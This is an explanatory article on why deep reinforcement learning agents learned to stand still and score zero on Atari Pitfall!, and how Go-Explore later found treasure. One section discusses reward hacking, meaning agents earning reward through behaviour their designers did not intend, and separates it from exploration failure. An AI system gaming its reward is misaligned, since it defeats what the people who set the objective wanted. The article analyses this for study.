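# Zero scores and stand-still policies of deep reinforcement learning agents on Atari Pitfall!

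## What does Pitfall! ask of an agent, and what did early agents score?

Pitfall! is a jungle treasure hunt that David Crane designed and Activision published in 1982 for the Atari 2600, a home video game console. Three decades later, it became one of several dozen Atari games that researchers use as a common set of tests for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Pitfall! turned out to be among the hardest of these games.

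*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reported human-level play on 42 of 57 Atari games. On Pitfall!, the same method scored zero, which is also what a player gets by standing still away from hazards. Excluding agents that learned from recordings of human play or were tested on a version of the game without randomness, no learning agent scored above zero until late 2018.

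### The rules and the scoring

The player steers Pitfall Harry through 255 rooms with a 20-minute time limit. The game shows one room at a time, and the next appears when Harry walks off the edge of the screen. Harry can run, jump, climb ladders and swing on vines. There is also an underground level, where crossing one screen moves Harry three rooms along. The map forms a loop, so the last room adjoins the first.

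The rooms hold 32 treasures, or about one for every eight rooms. The treasures range from a money bag worth 2,000 points to a diamond ring worth 5,000. Rolling logs and open holes take away small numbers of points, sometimes as little as one point at a time, according to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019). Harry has three lives and can lose one to quicksand, tar pits, fire, scorpions, snakes or crocodiles.

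Players start with 2,000 points, and the treasures are worth 112,000 in total, an average of 3,500 each. The human world record of 114,000 is therefore a perfect game, with every treasure collected and no points lost. Such a game must also be fast, since 20 minutes spread over 255 rooms leaves less than five seconds for each.

### How the score becomes a reward

Most of this research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) built around an Atari emulator. The learning program, or agent, receives the screen image and picks one of 18 joystick inputs. It then gets a reward, which for most games is the change in score since the previous frame.

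In Pitfall!, an agent's reward is the change in its score. Collecting a money bag gives a reward of 2,000, touching a log gives a small negative reward, and avoiding everything gives nothing. The 2,000 points that Harry starts with don't count because they are not a change. Researchers therefore report a score of 0 for an agent that finds no treasure and loses no points, even though the on-screen counter still reads 2,000.

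What the agent learns is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what is on the screen. Many agents get there by way of a value estimate: a prediction, for each action, of how much reward will follow. Written out, the value of action *a* in situation *s* is the expected sum

Q(s, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Discounting applies only to learning. The scores that researchers publish are plain sums of points.

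An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether another was better. The usual remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent acts randomly a small share of the time, epsilon, and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. To encourage exploration further, some agents also give themselves an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching novel states. In the count-based version, the bonus is larger the less often the agent has seen similar states.

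The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Google DeepMind presented in 2015, made Atari games famous in the field. Its neural network takes in the last four frames and outputs one value for each action. After a step that brings reward r and leads to situation s′, training moves the old estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the standard settings. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Epsilon, the probability of taking a random action, falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps, and training clips every reward to between −1 and 1. Training on one game takes 200 million frames, which is about a week of computing, or some 38 days of play at the console's own speed.

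### How researchers vary the test

The original console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment starts every game in the same state. The same sequence of inputs therefore always produces the same game, and an agent can score well by memorising a sequence. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) measured how well memorising can score, using a program called the Brute, which records past action sequences and favours those that scored well. On Space Invaders the Brute averaged 1,432 points, about twice DQN's 673.

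Researchers commonly close this loophole in two ways. With random no-ops, the game starts with up to 30 idle actions before the agent takes control. In most Atari games this changes where the hazards are at that point, but everything afterward remains predictable. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game. At each time step, the emulator may repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one, usually with a probability of 25%. Under sticky actions, the Brute's average score on Space Invaders fell to 148, while DQN's stayed about the same, at 687.

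A less common method, human starts, starts the agent from one of 100 positions in an expert's game and counts only the points scored after that. On Pitfall!, agents rank differently under human starts than under no-op starts.

### The early scores

Pitfall! was not among the 49 games in DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver list those 49 and add eight more, including Pitfall! (spelled "Pit Fall"), but leave its DQN entry blank. The earliest DQN score for the game appears to be the one Wang and colleagues published in November 2015, and Ecoffet and colleagues cite that paper for the score.

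In the table below, the scores from random play to dueling DQN come from Wang and colleagues, who began each episode with a random number of no-ops. The rest come from a compilation by Ecoffet and colleagues, which mixes scores measured with no-ops, sticky actions and human starts, so small differences between those rows mean little.

| Player | What sets it apart | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Chooses every action by chance | −229.4 |
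| Average human | | 6,463.7 |
| DQN | Learns action values with a deep network | −286.1 |
| Double DQN | Corrects DQN's overestimated values | −29.9 |
| Dueling DQN | Estimates the worth of a situation apart from that of each action | 0 |
| A3C | Trains many copies of the agent in parallel | −78 |
| Pop-Art | Rescales rewards automatically | −3 |
| DQN with count-based bonuses | Adds an intrinsic reward for rarely seen states | 0 |
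| C51 | Predicts a distribution of future reward, not just the average | 0 |
| Rainbow | Combines several improvements to DQN | 0 |
| RND | Adds an intrinsic reward for novelty, based on prediction error | −3 |

The average human score is worth roughly two treasures, while no agent scored the value of even one. Ecoffet and colleagues note that agents without intrinsic rewards stayed at or below zero even with as many as 22 billion frames of training, more than eleven years of continuous play.

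With no-op starts, DQN scored about 57 points below random play. This is weak evidence that DQN is worse, because Wang and colleagues report no measure of spread for either score, and the order reverses with human starts, where random play scored −348.8 and DQN −113.2. Prioritised DQN, a variant that replays its most informative experiences more often, also scored below random play, with −356.5 from no-op starts and −427.0 from human starts. Ecoffet and colleagues list a prioritised DQN score of −15, taken from a different paper, so these figures can differ considerably between publications.

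The later rise to zero came largely from avoiding losses. Dueling DQN's score of 0 is 286 points above DQN's −286.1, a gain equal to one seventh of the least valuable treasure, the 2,000-point money bag. Collecting a single money bag in every hundred games would have added 20 points to an agent's average. Agents that scored 0 and −3 are very unlikely to have done even that, unless their losses canceled the gains almost exactly.

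Machado and colleagues recorded the same rise to zero within one agent's training. They ran Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that uses hand-designed image features instead of a deep network, 24 times with sticky actions and a five-minute limit on each game. Its average score was −0.3 after 10 million frames, −0.1 after 50 million and 0.0 after 100 million. At 200 million it was still 0.0, with no measurable spread between runs. With more training, the agent stopped losing points but found no treasure. The zero score was therefore not peculiar to deep learning. Under the same conditions, the deep agent DQN stayed between about −21 and −28 throughout.

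### What doing nothing is worth

To compare results across games with very different scoring, researchers usually convert them into a human-normalised score:

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On this scale random play sits at 0% and, in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a professional games tester sits at 100%. For an agent that scores 0 on Pitfall!, Wang and colleagues' no-op figures give

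(0 − (−229.4)) / (6,463.7 − (−229.4)) = 229.4 / 6,693.1 ≈ 3.4%.

Doing nothing therefore earns a small positive percentage, because random play runs into logs and falls into holes, which an idle player can avoid. Wang and colleagues report this 3.4% for dueling DQN, against 3.0% for Double DQN and −0.8% for DQN. These percentages can be mistaken for slow progress toward human play. On Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game in which rewards are very hard to find, random play scores 0, so a score of 0 converts to 0%.

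The effect is larger with human starts. Random play scores lower there, so an agent that gained and lost no points would get about 5.5%. All five agents that Wang and colleagues tested this way fell below that level, and the best, dueling DQN, got 4.8%.

### What the agents were doing

Before deep reinforcement learning came to Atari, Bellemare and colleagues found three games, Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, in which a baseline that took no action beat every learning agent by "essentially refusing to play". They mention Pitfall! as an icon of early video games and print a screenshot of it, but it does not appear in their results. In Journey Escape, the idle baseline scored 0 and the best learning agent −8,441. Positive scores were possible, since a search program that could try out moves in the emulator before choosing scored 7,683. Learning agents did not catch up with the idle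 baseline on Pitfall! as they did fairly soon on Tennis, where DQN was winning by 2015, with 12.2 points in Wang and colleagues' no-op test.

Ecoffet and colleagues write that the agents learned a policy that effectively does nothing, in which Harry either stands completely still or moves back and forth near the start of the game. They attribute this to the lack of positive rewards and the frequency of negative ones. Their evidence for this behavior is a video, and they don't count how many agents or training runs ended this way, but the scores at or just below zero fit the description well. The 2015 DQN fits it less well, since an agent that loses 286 points must be running into something.

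## Why did agents learn to stand still?

Standing still is a poor way to play Pitfall!, but it scores better than almost anything an untrained agent is likely to try. An agent whose learning method favors whatever has scored best so far can therefore learn to stand still long before it finds a treasure.

### A toy corridor

In a simplified illustration of the game, a 4,000-point treasure lies at the far end of a corridor. To reach it, the agent must choose 20 times in a row to step forward rather than stay put. Each step forward loses the agent 1 point. Staying put earns 0 and ends the attempt, and the agent starts again at the entrance. The best policy is to walk the whole way, which earns 4,000 − 20 = 3,980 points.

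An agent that chooses at random reaches the treasure with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. In the meantime, it gathers plenty of evidence that walking loses points, about 1 per attempt on average. The treasure adds only 4,000 / 2²⁰ points to that average, or about 0.004.

DQN's update rule turns this experience into a policy. Suppose all value estimates start at 0. One step forward gives a reward of −1, and the best next action, staying, has an estimated value of 0. The update therefore moves the estimate for walking toward −1 + 0.99 × 0 = −1, while the estimate for staying remains 0. Staying is now the preferred action wherever the agent has tried walking. A neural network will probably extend that preference to similar-looking parts of the corridor that the agent has never visited.

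From here on, the agent steps forward only by random choice. With epsilon at 0.1, it acts randomly one time in ten, and half of those random actions are steps forward. Each step therefore has a probability of 0.05, and the chance of taking all 20 falls to 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. In 100 million attempts, random play would find the treasure about 95 times, while the trained agent would almost certainly never find it. Learning has made exploration worse, even though the agent correctly learned that taking a step and then stopping loses a point.

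The corridor combines two difficulties that Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish. Rewards are sparse when an agent must take a long, precise sequence of actions, often hundreds, to get from one reward to the next. They are deceptive when misleading feedback along the way leaves the agent stuck on a policy that is better than similar policies but far from the best. In the corridor, the 20 choices make the reward sparse and the 1-point penalty makes it deceptive. Without the penalty, an agent that broke ties at random would keep finding the treasure once in a million attempts.

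An agent that moves at random in Pitfall! will run into logs and holes long before it reaches a treasure, even though walking itself loses no points and a skilled player can avoid every loss. Machado and colleagues write that random exploration is more likely to bring negative rewards than positive ones, so many simpler agents learn that staying put is "the myopically best policy". They add that random walks dither, and suggest that agents may need to commit to a decision for longer.

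### What clipping and discounting add

Many Atari agents would have undervalued a treasure even if they had found one, because their training clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Under clipping, a 4,000-point treasure counts only as much as a 1-point loss. If Harry loses 1 point ten times on the way to such a treasure, the game score rises by 3,990, but the clipped rewards add up to −10 + 1 = −9, which is worse than the 0 he would get by standing still.

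Researchers clipped rewards because scores differ greatly between games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that clipping limits the size of the training targets, which makes it easier to find one learning rate that works for all games. However, the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a radical change of objective because, if all rewards are larger than 1, the agent maximizes how often it gets a reward rather than its total reward. This objective is a bad one for Pitfall!, where losses are frequent and treasures are rare.

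Discounting further reduces the value of a distant treasure. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of its original value, or about 0.7%. Atari agents commonly choose an action every four frames, so 500 steps take only about 33 seconds of play. Even so, Machado and colleagues note that agents generally perform better when they train on discounted rewards.

The table below shows what a 4,000-point treasure 500 steps away is worth to an agent now.

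| | No discounting | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Game points | 4,000 | about 26 |
| Clipped reward | 1 | about 0.007 |

With both clipping and discounting, an immediate 1-point loss counts about 150 times as much as this treasure. Even a later 1-point loss on the way to the treasure outweighs it, because discounting shrinks earlier rewards and losses less.

### Which cause mattered most?

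Removing reward clipping doesn't help an agent that never finds a treasure, and agents trained without clipping also failed. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compared three versions of Double DQN: the usual one with clipping, one without clipping, and one that used Pop-Art's rescaling instead. The Pop-Art agent is the one that scored −3 on Pitfall!. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, several later agents also train on unclipped rewards by compressing their value estimates. Some variants of one such agent, DeepMind's R2D2 (2019), still scored zero.

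Clipping becomes a serious obstacle once an agent has a way to reach the treasures. Ecoffet and colleagues trained agents by starting them at points along routes that led to treasure, so the agents did not have to discover those routes by chance. They report that clipping still made learning "nearly impossible" because it greatly increased the importance of avoiding losses relative to collecting treasure, so they had to scale the rewards down instead.

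The role of discounting is harder to judge, because none of these experiments varied it separately. It was probably secondary. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no clipping, a treasure 500 steps away is still worth about 26 points, which outweighs quite a few 1-point losses.

Searching for treasure can lose more points than it gains, even for a program that finds some. *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning* (Keramati, Whang and colleagues, 2018) describes SOORL, a program that was given the positions of the objects in the game and a set of ready-made actions. SOORL planned ahead and treated anything it had not yet tried as potentially valuable. In a version of the game without randomness, it collected a treasure within 50 games in more than 80% of runs. Yet its average score over all games was −193.5, and it could have scored 0 by standing still.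 An agent that evaluates exploration by its average score could therefore learn to stop exploring.

Weak exploration seems to be the decisive cause, given how rare the treasures are. It is enough to explain why agents without human help or game-specific information did not score. The penalties explain why so many of them stood still instead of wandering around.

### The contrast with Montezuma's Revenge

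Rewards are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge, but mistakes do not reduce the score, so the score gives an agent no reason to stop moving. In the tests by Machado and colleagues, DQN averaged 0.0 on that game after 200 million frames, which means that it found no reward. Sarsa(λ) got the same score on Pitfall!, where an agent has to avoid losing points to get a zero.

This difference may help explain why novelty bonuses worked much better on Montezuma's Revenge. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues tested a count-based bonus in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, while one without it had visited two.

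They also ran A3C with the bonus on 60 games. The scores below are averages after 200 million frames with sticky actions.

| Game | A3C | A3C with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.06 | 142.50 |
| Pitfall! | −8.83 | −155.97 |
| Tennis | −12.44 | −20.49 |

On Pitfall! the bonus made the score much worse. Without sticky actions the drop was even larger, from −6.98 to −259.09. The most likely explanation is that the bonus got the agent to move around, and it lost points by doing so without reaching any treasure.

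The size of the bonus fits this account. In the A3C experiments it was

0.01 / √(N + 0.01)

where N is the estimated number of earlier visits to similar screens. A completely new screen earned 0.1, and a screen with 100 earlier visits earned 0.001. One clipped loss therefore canceled the bonus for ten new screens. But the agent could collect a bonus at every step, so a short stretch of new scenery was enough to pay for a collision. As the scenery became familiar, the payments dried up.

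Other agents with novelty bonuses did badly on Pitfall! but well on Montezuma's Revenge. In the compilation by Ecoffet and colleagues, RND scored 11,347 on Montezuma's Revenge and −3 on Pitfall!. Deep Curiosity Search, which rewards an agent for visiting new places within a single game, scored 3,500 and −186. RND's Pitfall! score is close to an idle player's, while Deep Curiosity Search evidently kept moving and losing points.

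Rewards are also sparser in Pitfall! than in Montezuma's Revenge, so comparing the two games does not isolate the effect of penalties. An agent can pick up a key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whereas most rooms in Pitfall! hold no treasure.

### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues propose two reasons why a bonus for novelty did not get agents as far as a treasure, and call them detachment and derailment.

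Detachment means that an agent loses track of a promising place to explore. For example, an agent might start between two mazes, explore half of the west maze, and collect the novelty bonuses there. It then happens to enter the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers bonuses, but the agent has already used up the ones along the way there. It has probably also forgotten the route, since neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. A store of past experience could prevent this in principle, but it would have to be very large, and large stores can make training unstable.

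Derailment happens when an agent is drawn back to a promising place but fails to get there. Most agents with novelty bonuses still rely on random actions to discover anything new, and those actions also disrupt the journey back. As an agent explores further, it gets back to where it left off less often. Suppose the agent in the toy corridor has learned to walk to the end, but epsilon is still 0.1. It makes a wrong choice 5% of the time, so it completes the 20 steps with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In a 100-step corridor, the probability would be about 0.6%.

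Both problems are hypothetical, and they also apply to Montezuma's Revenge, so they cannot by themselves explain why the same bonuses did so much worse on Pitfall!. They may help explain why the greater distance between rewards would hurt, because an agent needs to return to the edge of known territory many times, and in Pitfall! it may also lose points on every trip.

### Was standing still reward hacking?

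Reward hacking means earning a high reward, under the reward function as written, through behavior that the designer did not want. Nobody wanted Pitfall Harry to stand still, but unwanted behavior can also come from an agent that has failed to discover what its reward function rewards. The two cases can look identical from the outside.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, distinguishes reward hacking from exploration failure by comparing what the agent learned with the best policy for the reward as written. Its example is a grid of 25 squares, with a goal worth 10 points and two pits that end the game. Entering a pit normally lost the agent 10 points. When Jueng changed this penalty to a reward of 5, the agent learned to go into a pit in all ten training runs. This was an exploration failure, though Jueng at first took it for reward hacking. The best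 policy was still to walk to the goal, which was worth 6.38 points from the start, after discounting and step penalties, against about 4.0 for a pit. But the pit was closer and ended the game, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn about the goal.

With a reward of 20 for the pit, the agent again chose the pit in all ten runs. This time, going into the pit was the best policy for the reward as written, so the mistake was in the reward the designer wrote. The pit became the best choice once its reward exceeded about 7.8.

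By this test, standing still in Pitfall! is an exploration failure if the reward is the game score, because it earns 0, far less than an average human player scores. Bellemare and colleagues similarly list Pitfall! under hard exploration with sparse reward. They put Kung-Fu Master in a separate category, for games in which simple exploration finds a "score exploit", a way to maximize the score without doing what the game is about.

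The answer is less clear for agents trained on clipped and discounted rewards. Under those rewards, standing still beats any route on which Harry loses even one point before reaching a single treasure. A route without losses is better than standing still, and the perfect human game proves that such routes exist. However, a loss-free route to a treasure 500 steps away is better by only about 0.007. For an agent that cannot yet dodge every hazard, standing still may well be the best policy available to it.

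The researchers' decision to clip rewards was therefore partly at fault. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that, in general, clipping can produce poor policies when the clipped objective is a bad match for the true one. But Pop-Art's score suggests that correcting the reward would not have been enough. Exploration failure is the better overall explanation, though clipping made the problem worse.

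### Other cases of learned inaction

Machado and colleagues pair Pitfall! with Tennis as games in which random exploration mostly brings negative rewards. Their results on the two games are similar. Sarsa(λ) scored −0.1 on Tennis from 10 million frames onward, close to the 0 a player gets by avoiding play. DQN kept losing points in both games, and lost heavily in Tennis, where it ended at −23.9. By Jueng's test, avoiding play in Tennis is also an exploration failure, because winning points would bring a higher reward.

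Agents learned to play despite penalties much more easily in Tennis, however, as the winning DQN in Wang and colleagues' test showed. Machado and colleagues note that newer agents could sometimes overcome the deterrent effect of negative rewards. A player can win a point in Tennis within a single rally, so an agent does not need a long run of lucky choices to discover that playing can earn reward. This supports the view that penalties alone were not the decisive problem in Pitfall!.

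Ecoffet and colleagues give a hypothetical example from outside games. A robot searches a disaster area and gets a reward for each survivor it finds. Survivors are few and far apart, so the reward is sparse. The designers add a sensible-looking penalty for damage to the robot. Early in training, the robot is much more likely to damage itself by moving around than to find anyone, so it may learn not to explore at all.

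Jueng's comparison would be useful here because the two diagnoses need different fixes. If the damage penalty is so large that staying put is the best policy, the designers need to change the reward. If finding survivors would still earn more reward than staying put, they need to improve the robot's exploration. Removing the penalty in that case might make learning easier, but it would also remove the legitimate goal of avoiding damage.

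## How did Go-Explore find the treasure?

Go-Explore left the penalties in Pitfall! in place and changed how the program explores. Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed it at Uber AI Labs, announced their first results in November 2018 and published a full paper in 2019. The method has two phases. The first searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions without using a neural network. The second trains a network to match that score when the game varies between attempts.

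### The search

The search keeps an archive of the cells it has reached. A cell is a group of game situations similar enough to count as one place. For each cell, the archive stores the best known trajectory (the list of actions that leads there from the start of the game), that trajectory's score, and a saved copy of the emulator's state.

The archive begins with a single cell, the start of the game. The program then repeats four steps:

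1. Choose a cell at random, with better odds for cells that it has visited less often.
2. Restore the emulator to the state saved with that cell.
3. Take 100 random actions, each of which repeats the previous one with a probability of 95%.
4. Add every new cell along the way to the archive. If a known cell came up with a higher score than before, or with the same score after fewer actions, replace its old trajectory and saved state.

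In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) make the probability of choosing a cell proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that passed through it. The program is therefore five times as likely to pick a cell with 3 such rounds as one with 99. This resembles the count-based bonus that lowered A3C's score on Pitfall!, but Go-Explore uses the count only to choose where the next round starts, not as a reward for an agent to learn from.

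Repeating actions makes random exploration less aimless. The program holds the same input for about 20 actions on average, or 1.3 seconds of play, long enough for Harry to run some distance in one direction.

Restoring the emulator prevents derailment because it takes the program straight back to the chosen cell, with no chance of a mistake on the way. The archive prevents detachment. In a game without randomness, the program could replay the stored actions instead, but that is slower. Stanley and Clune (2018) report in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that restoring let them solve the first level of Montezuma’s Revenge 45 times faster than replaying.

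### Why penalties do not stop it

A cell enters the archive the first time the program reaches it, whatever the score. If Harry loses 30 points on the way to a new room, the program stores the room with a score of −30 and can explore from there. The score matters only when the program compares two routes to the same cell. Penalties therefore make it prefer routes that lose fewer points, but do not stop it from exploring new cells. The program also trains no policy during this phase, so it cannot learn to stand still.

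In the toy corridor, random play reached the treasure about once in a million attempts. Suppose that each step of the corridor is a cell and that the program picks among the stored cells with equal odds. With k cells in the archive, it picks the farthest one with a probability of 1/k and then steps forward with a probability of 1/2. It therefore needs at most 2k rounds, on average, to add the next cell. The whole corridor takes at most

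2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420

rounds on average. The 1-point penalty does not enter into the calculation.

Once the program has picked up a treasure, its score is thousands of points higher in every cell it reaches afterwards. The new trajectories to those cells replace older ones without the treasure, and later rounds build on them. The program can therefore collect one treasure after another, although each round of exploration is still random.

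### What counts as the same place

Ecoffet and colleagues tried two kinds of cells in 2019. The first kind needs no information about the game. The program shrinks the screen image to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of gray, and situations that produce the same tiny image belong to the same cell. This worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, where the search reached 37 rooms on average and solved the first level in 65% of runs. On Pitfall! the search found about 22 rooms and no reward.

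The second kind of cell uses domain knowledge, which is information about the game that people supply. For Pitfall!, this was the room number and Harry's position on the screen, which short handwritten programs can read from the image. With these cells, the search reached all 255 rooms and found trajectories that scored 70,264 points on average, the value of about 20 treasures.

The difference probably arises because many rooms in Pitfall! look almost the same. When Harry enters a new room that resembles an old one, their tiny images match, and the program treats the new room as one he has already visited. It keeps the new trajectory only if it scores higher than the old one, or scores the same with fewer actions. Before the first treasure, a longer trajectory past more hazards will rarely meet either condition, so the program usually discards it and keeps no record of the new room. With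 room numbers, the program can distinguish the two rooms.

Stanley and Clune believe the look-alike rooms explain what happened, and the good results on Montezuma's Revenge fit that explanation. Gallouédec and Dellandréa argue more generally in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* that Go-Explore can completely fail to explore if the cells do not carry enough information.

A room number and a position give an agent much less help than a recording of expert play, but in 2019 Go-Explore found about 20 treasures with them and none without them. Choosing this information still requires someone to know what matters in the game. *Intelligent Go-Explore*, a later project that uses large pretrained models to guide the search, criticizes the original method for this reliance, arguing that designing rules by hand for which states to save and explore from is time-consuming and generally infeasible.

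However, good cells alone are probably not enough. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that got a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for all four shelves within 20 million frames. An agent with a count-based intrinsic reward for visiting the same cells never found a reward, even with at least 50 times as many frames. This result is only indirect evidence about Pitfall! because it comes from a different task.

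### Turning a trajectory into a player

A trajectory is a fixed list of inputs, so if the game starts a few frames later than it did during the search, Harry may jump too early and land on a log. The second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, trains a neural network to get a similar score when the timing varies. The network receives only the screen image, even if the search used room numbers.

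The training method comes from OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration*, which used a recording of a human player. The agent starts near the end of the recording, and its starting point gradually moves backward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to climb the last ladder to the key. It then started a little earlier, where it had to jump over a skull, and later started from a rope above the floor. Eventually it could reach the key from the start of the game.

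Go-Explore uses its own trajectories in place of the human recording. On Pitfall!, an agent that starts shortly before a treasure needs only a few correct actions to collect it, so ordinary reinforcement learning has a reward to learn from. Once the agent does as well as the trajectory did from that starting point, training moves the start to an earlier point in the trajectory.

Ecoffet and colleagues made two changes for Pitfall! in 2019:

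- They multiplied all rewards by 0.001 instead of clipping them. A 4,000-point treasure then counts as 4 and a 1-point loss as 0.001. The numbers are small enough for stable training, and the treasure is still worth 4,000 times as much as the loss.
- They allowed the agent a deficit of 250 points. It could score up to 250 points less than the trajectory and still move on to an earlier starting point. Otherwise, a few collisions could have held up training indefinitely. The allowance is far too small to cover a missed treasure.

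Even with these changes, training on the full-length trajectories failed. The look-alike rooms are again a plausible cause. Two rooms may look the same on screen but require different actions, and a longer trajectory is likely to contain more such pairs.

Ecoffet and colleagues therefore cut the trajectories off at an average of about 35,800 points. The networks trained on these shortened trajectories averaged 59,494 points with both random no-ops and sticky actions. The best game reached 107,363 points, less than 5,000 below the maximum.

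The networks thus scored far more than the trajectories they had learned from. An earlier network, trained on a trajectory worth 22,505 points, had also scored 64,616 in its best game. Stanley and Clune attribute this to skills that carried over to new situations. A network that has learned to time its jumps over logs and crocodiles can keep playing after the trajectory ends. The game of 107,363 points also suggests that look-alike rooms do not always stop a network that plays from the screen.

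### The 2021 version

For the version published in *Nature* in 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues let the program adjust the image cells as the search went on. The program turns each frame gray, shrinks it to a chosen width and height, and reduces it to a chosen number of shades. At regular intervals it tries other values for these three settings on a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames, and keeps the ones with the highest value of

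H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that the sample produces and T is a target number. H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, with 1 for a perfectly even spread. Settings that produce twice the target number of cells have their value divided by √2, or about 1.4. This guards against lumping too many situations together, which hides new places, and against splitting them so finely that the archive becomes unmanageable.

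With these cells and no domain knowledge, the trained networks averaged 6,954 points on Pitfall!, compared with a human average of 6,463. The networks learned from trajectories that the program found within 2 billion frames, when the search's score was still slightly below the human average. With 5 billion frames, the search reached 7,875 points.

It is unclear which property of the new cells let the search find treasure when it had found none with the fixed 11-by-8 images. Adjusting the settings may have separated situations that the old images merged, but it cannot separate rooms that look identical. This may be why the score stayed far below the score achieved with room numbers.

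With domain knowledge, the networks averaged 102,571 points, about 92% of the 112,000 available. This time they trained on complete trajectories, each the highest-scoring from a separate run of the search. Ecoffet and colleagues had changed several parts of the training since 2019, so it is unclear from this result which change made the score possible.

One change replaced the fixed factor of 0.001 with an automatic one. The program computes the average size of the discounted future reward along the trajectories it has found, then scales rewards so that this average becomes 10. The same rule works for every game, including those where a typical reward is 1 point. The search has to come first, because an agent that has never found a treasure has no data on how large the rewards are.

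### The dispute over restoring the emulator

When Uber announced Go-Explore, The Register (2018) reported that some people were unconvinced because the method relied on the game being deterministic. A program that can return to any earlier moment and find it unchanged has an easier task than DQN or A3C, which had to start from the beginning after each game. OpenAI had already acknowledged a similar drawback of its backward training, which needs more control over the environment than other ways of learning from demonstrations.

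Part of the criticism concerned how the networks were tested. The first Pitfall! networks averaged over 21,000 points, but Stanley and Clune had varied the game only with random no-ops. When they tested the same networks with sticky actions, the average fell to 4,655, evidently because the networks had come to depend on predictable timing. Networks trained with sticky actions as well averaged 20,527, so the problem lay in the training conditions and was fairly easy to fix.

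The more difficult question was whether an agent should also have to face randomness while it learns. Stanley and Clune reply that many tasks require robustness only at test time. If a robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, it does not matter that its training began in a simulator without randomness. Learning algorithms also need enormous amounts of experience and can take unsafe actions while they learn, so Stanley and Clune expect most training to happen in simulators for the foreseeable future, and nearly all simulators can save and restore their state.

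Go-Explore's developers accept that some tasks have no simulator, and suggest separate benchmarks for the two cases. They had not yet tested Go-Explore with randomness during training. Their argument defends the method's usefulness well, but it also means that Go-Explore's scores measure something different from the scores of agents without access to saved states.

Ecoffet and colleagues later described a case in which restoring saved states could make the search settle on an unreliable route, even when a simulator is available. A robot has to cross a busy highway. There is a safe overpass some distance away, but no reliable way to cross the road directly because the traffic is different every time. A program that restores saved states can still cross directly by trying random moves until one works, saving its progress, and repeating this from the next spot. This route is shorter than the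 overpass, so it replaces the safe route in the archive. Robustification then has to teach a network a crossing that depended on luck, which may be impossible.

This was not a major obstacle in the Go-Explore experiments. Go-Explore scored 102,571 points on Pitfall! in tests with sticky actions, so most of what its search had found in the game did not depend on lucky timing.

### Returning by a learned policy

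Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that never restores the emulator. Instead, it trains a network during the search to travel to the cell the program chooses. The network gets the cells on the stored route as goals, one at a time, because distant goals are hard to learn. On the highway, this agent would have to cross again in new traffic every time, and would probably fail until it learned to use the overpass.

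The rewards also give this agent a reason to move. It earns 1 for each goal on the route and 3 for the last one. The program adds these to the game's own rewards, which it clips to between −2 and 2. A collision that loses 1 point cancels the reward for only one goal, and an agent that stands still earns nothing. Clipping probably does less harm here than it did to DQN, because the network does not have to discover which route is the most valuable. At test time, the program sets the highest-scoring cell in the archive as its goal.

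After reaching its destination, the agent explores either by taking random actions or by setting itself further goals. Both worked equally well at first. Goals became more effective as the network improved, since an agent that has learned to jump over a crocodile does not have to rediscover the jump by chance in every room. By the end, goals had led to about four times as many new cells as random actions.

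This version averaged 20,093 points on Pitfall!, with sticky actions during training and testing. The table compares it with the other two versions from 2021. The frame counts include the search and any robustification.

| Cells | How the search returns to a cell | Frames | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive images | Restores the emulator | 30 billion | 6,954 |
| Room and position | Restores the emulator | 25 billion | 102,571 |
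| Room and position | Learned policy | 10 billion | 20,093 |

The learned policy scored about a fifth as much as the version that used the same kind of cells but restored saved emulator states. This gap may overstate the advantage of restoring, because the learned policy trained on fewer frames and its score was still rising when training ended. Even so, it scored about three times the human average, so Go-Explore can find treasure on Pitfall! without restoring saved states. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested the learned policy only with domain knowledge, so their results do not show whether it could find any treasure from screen images alone.

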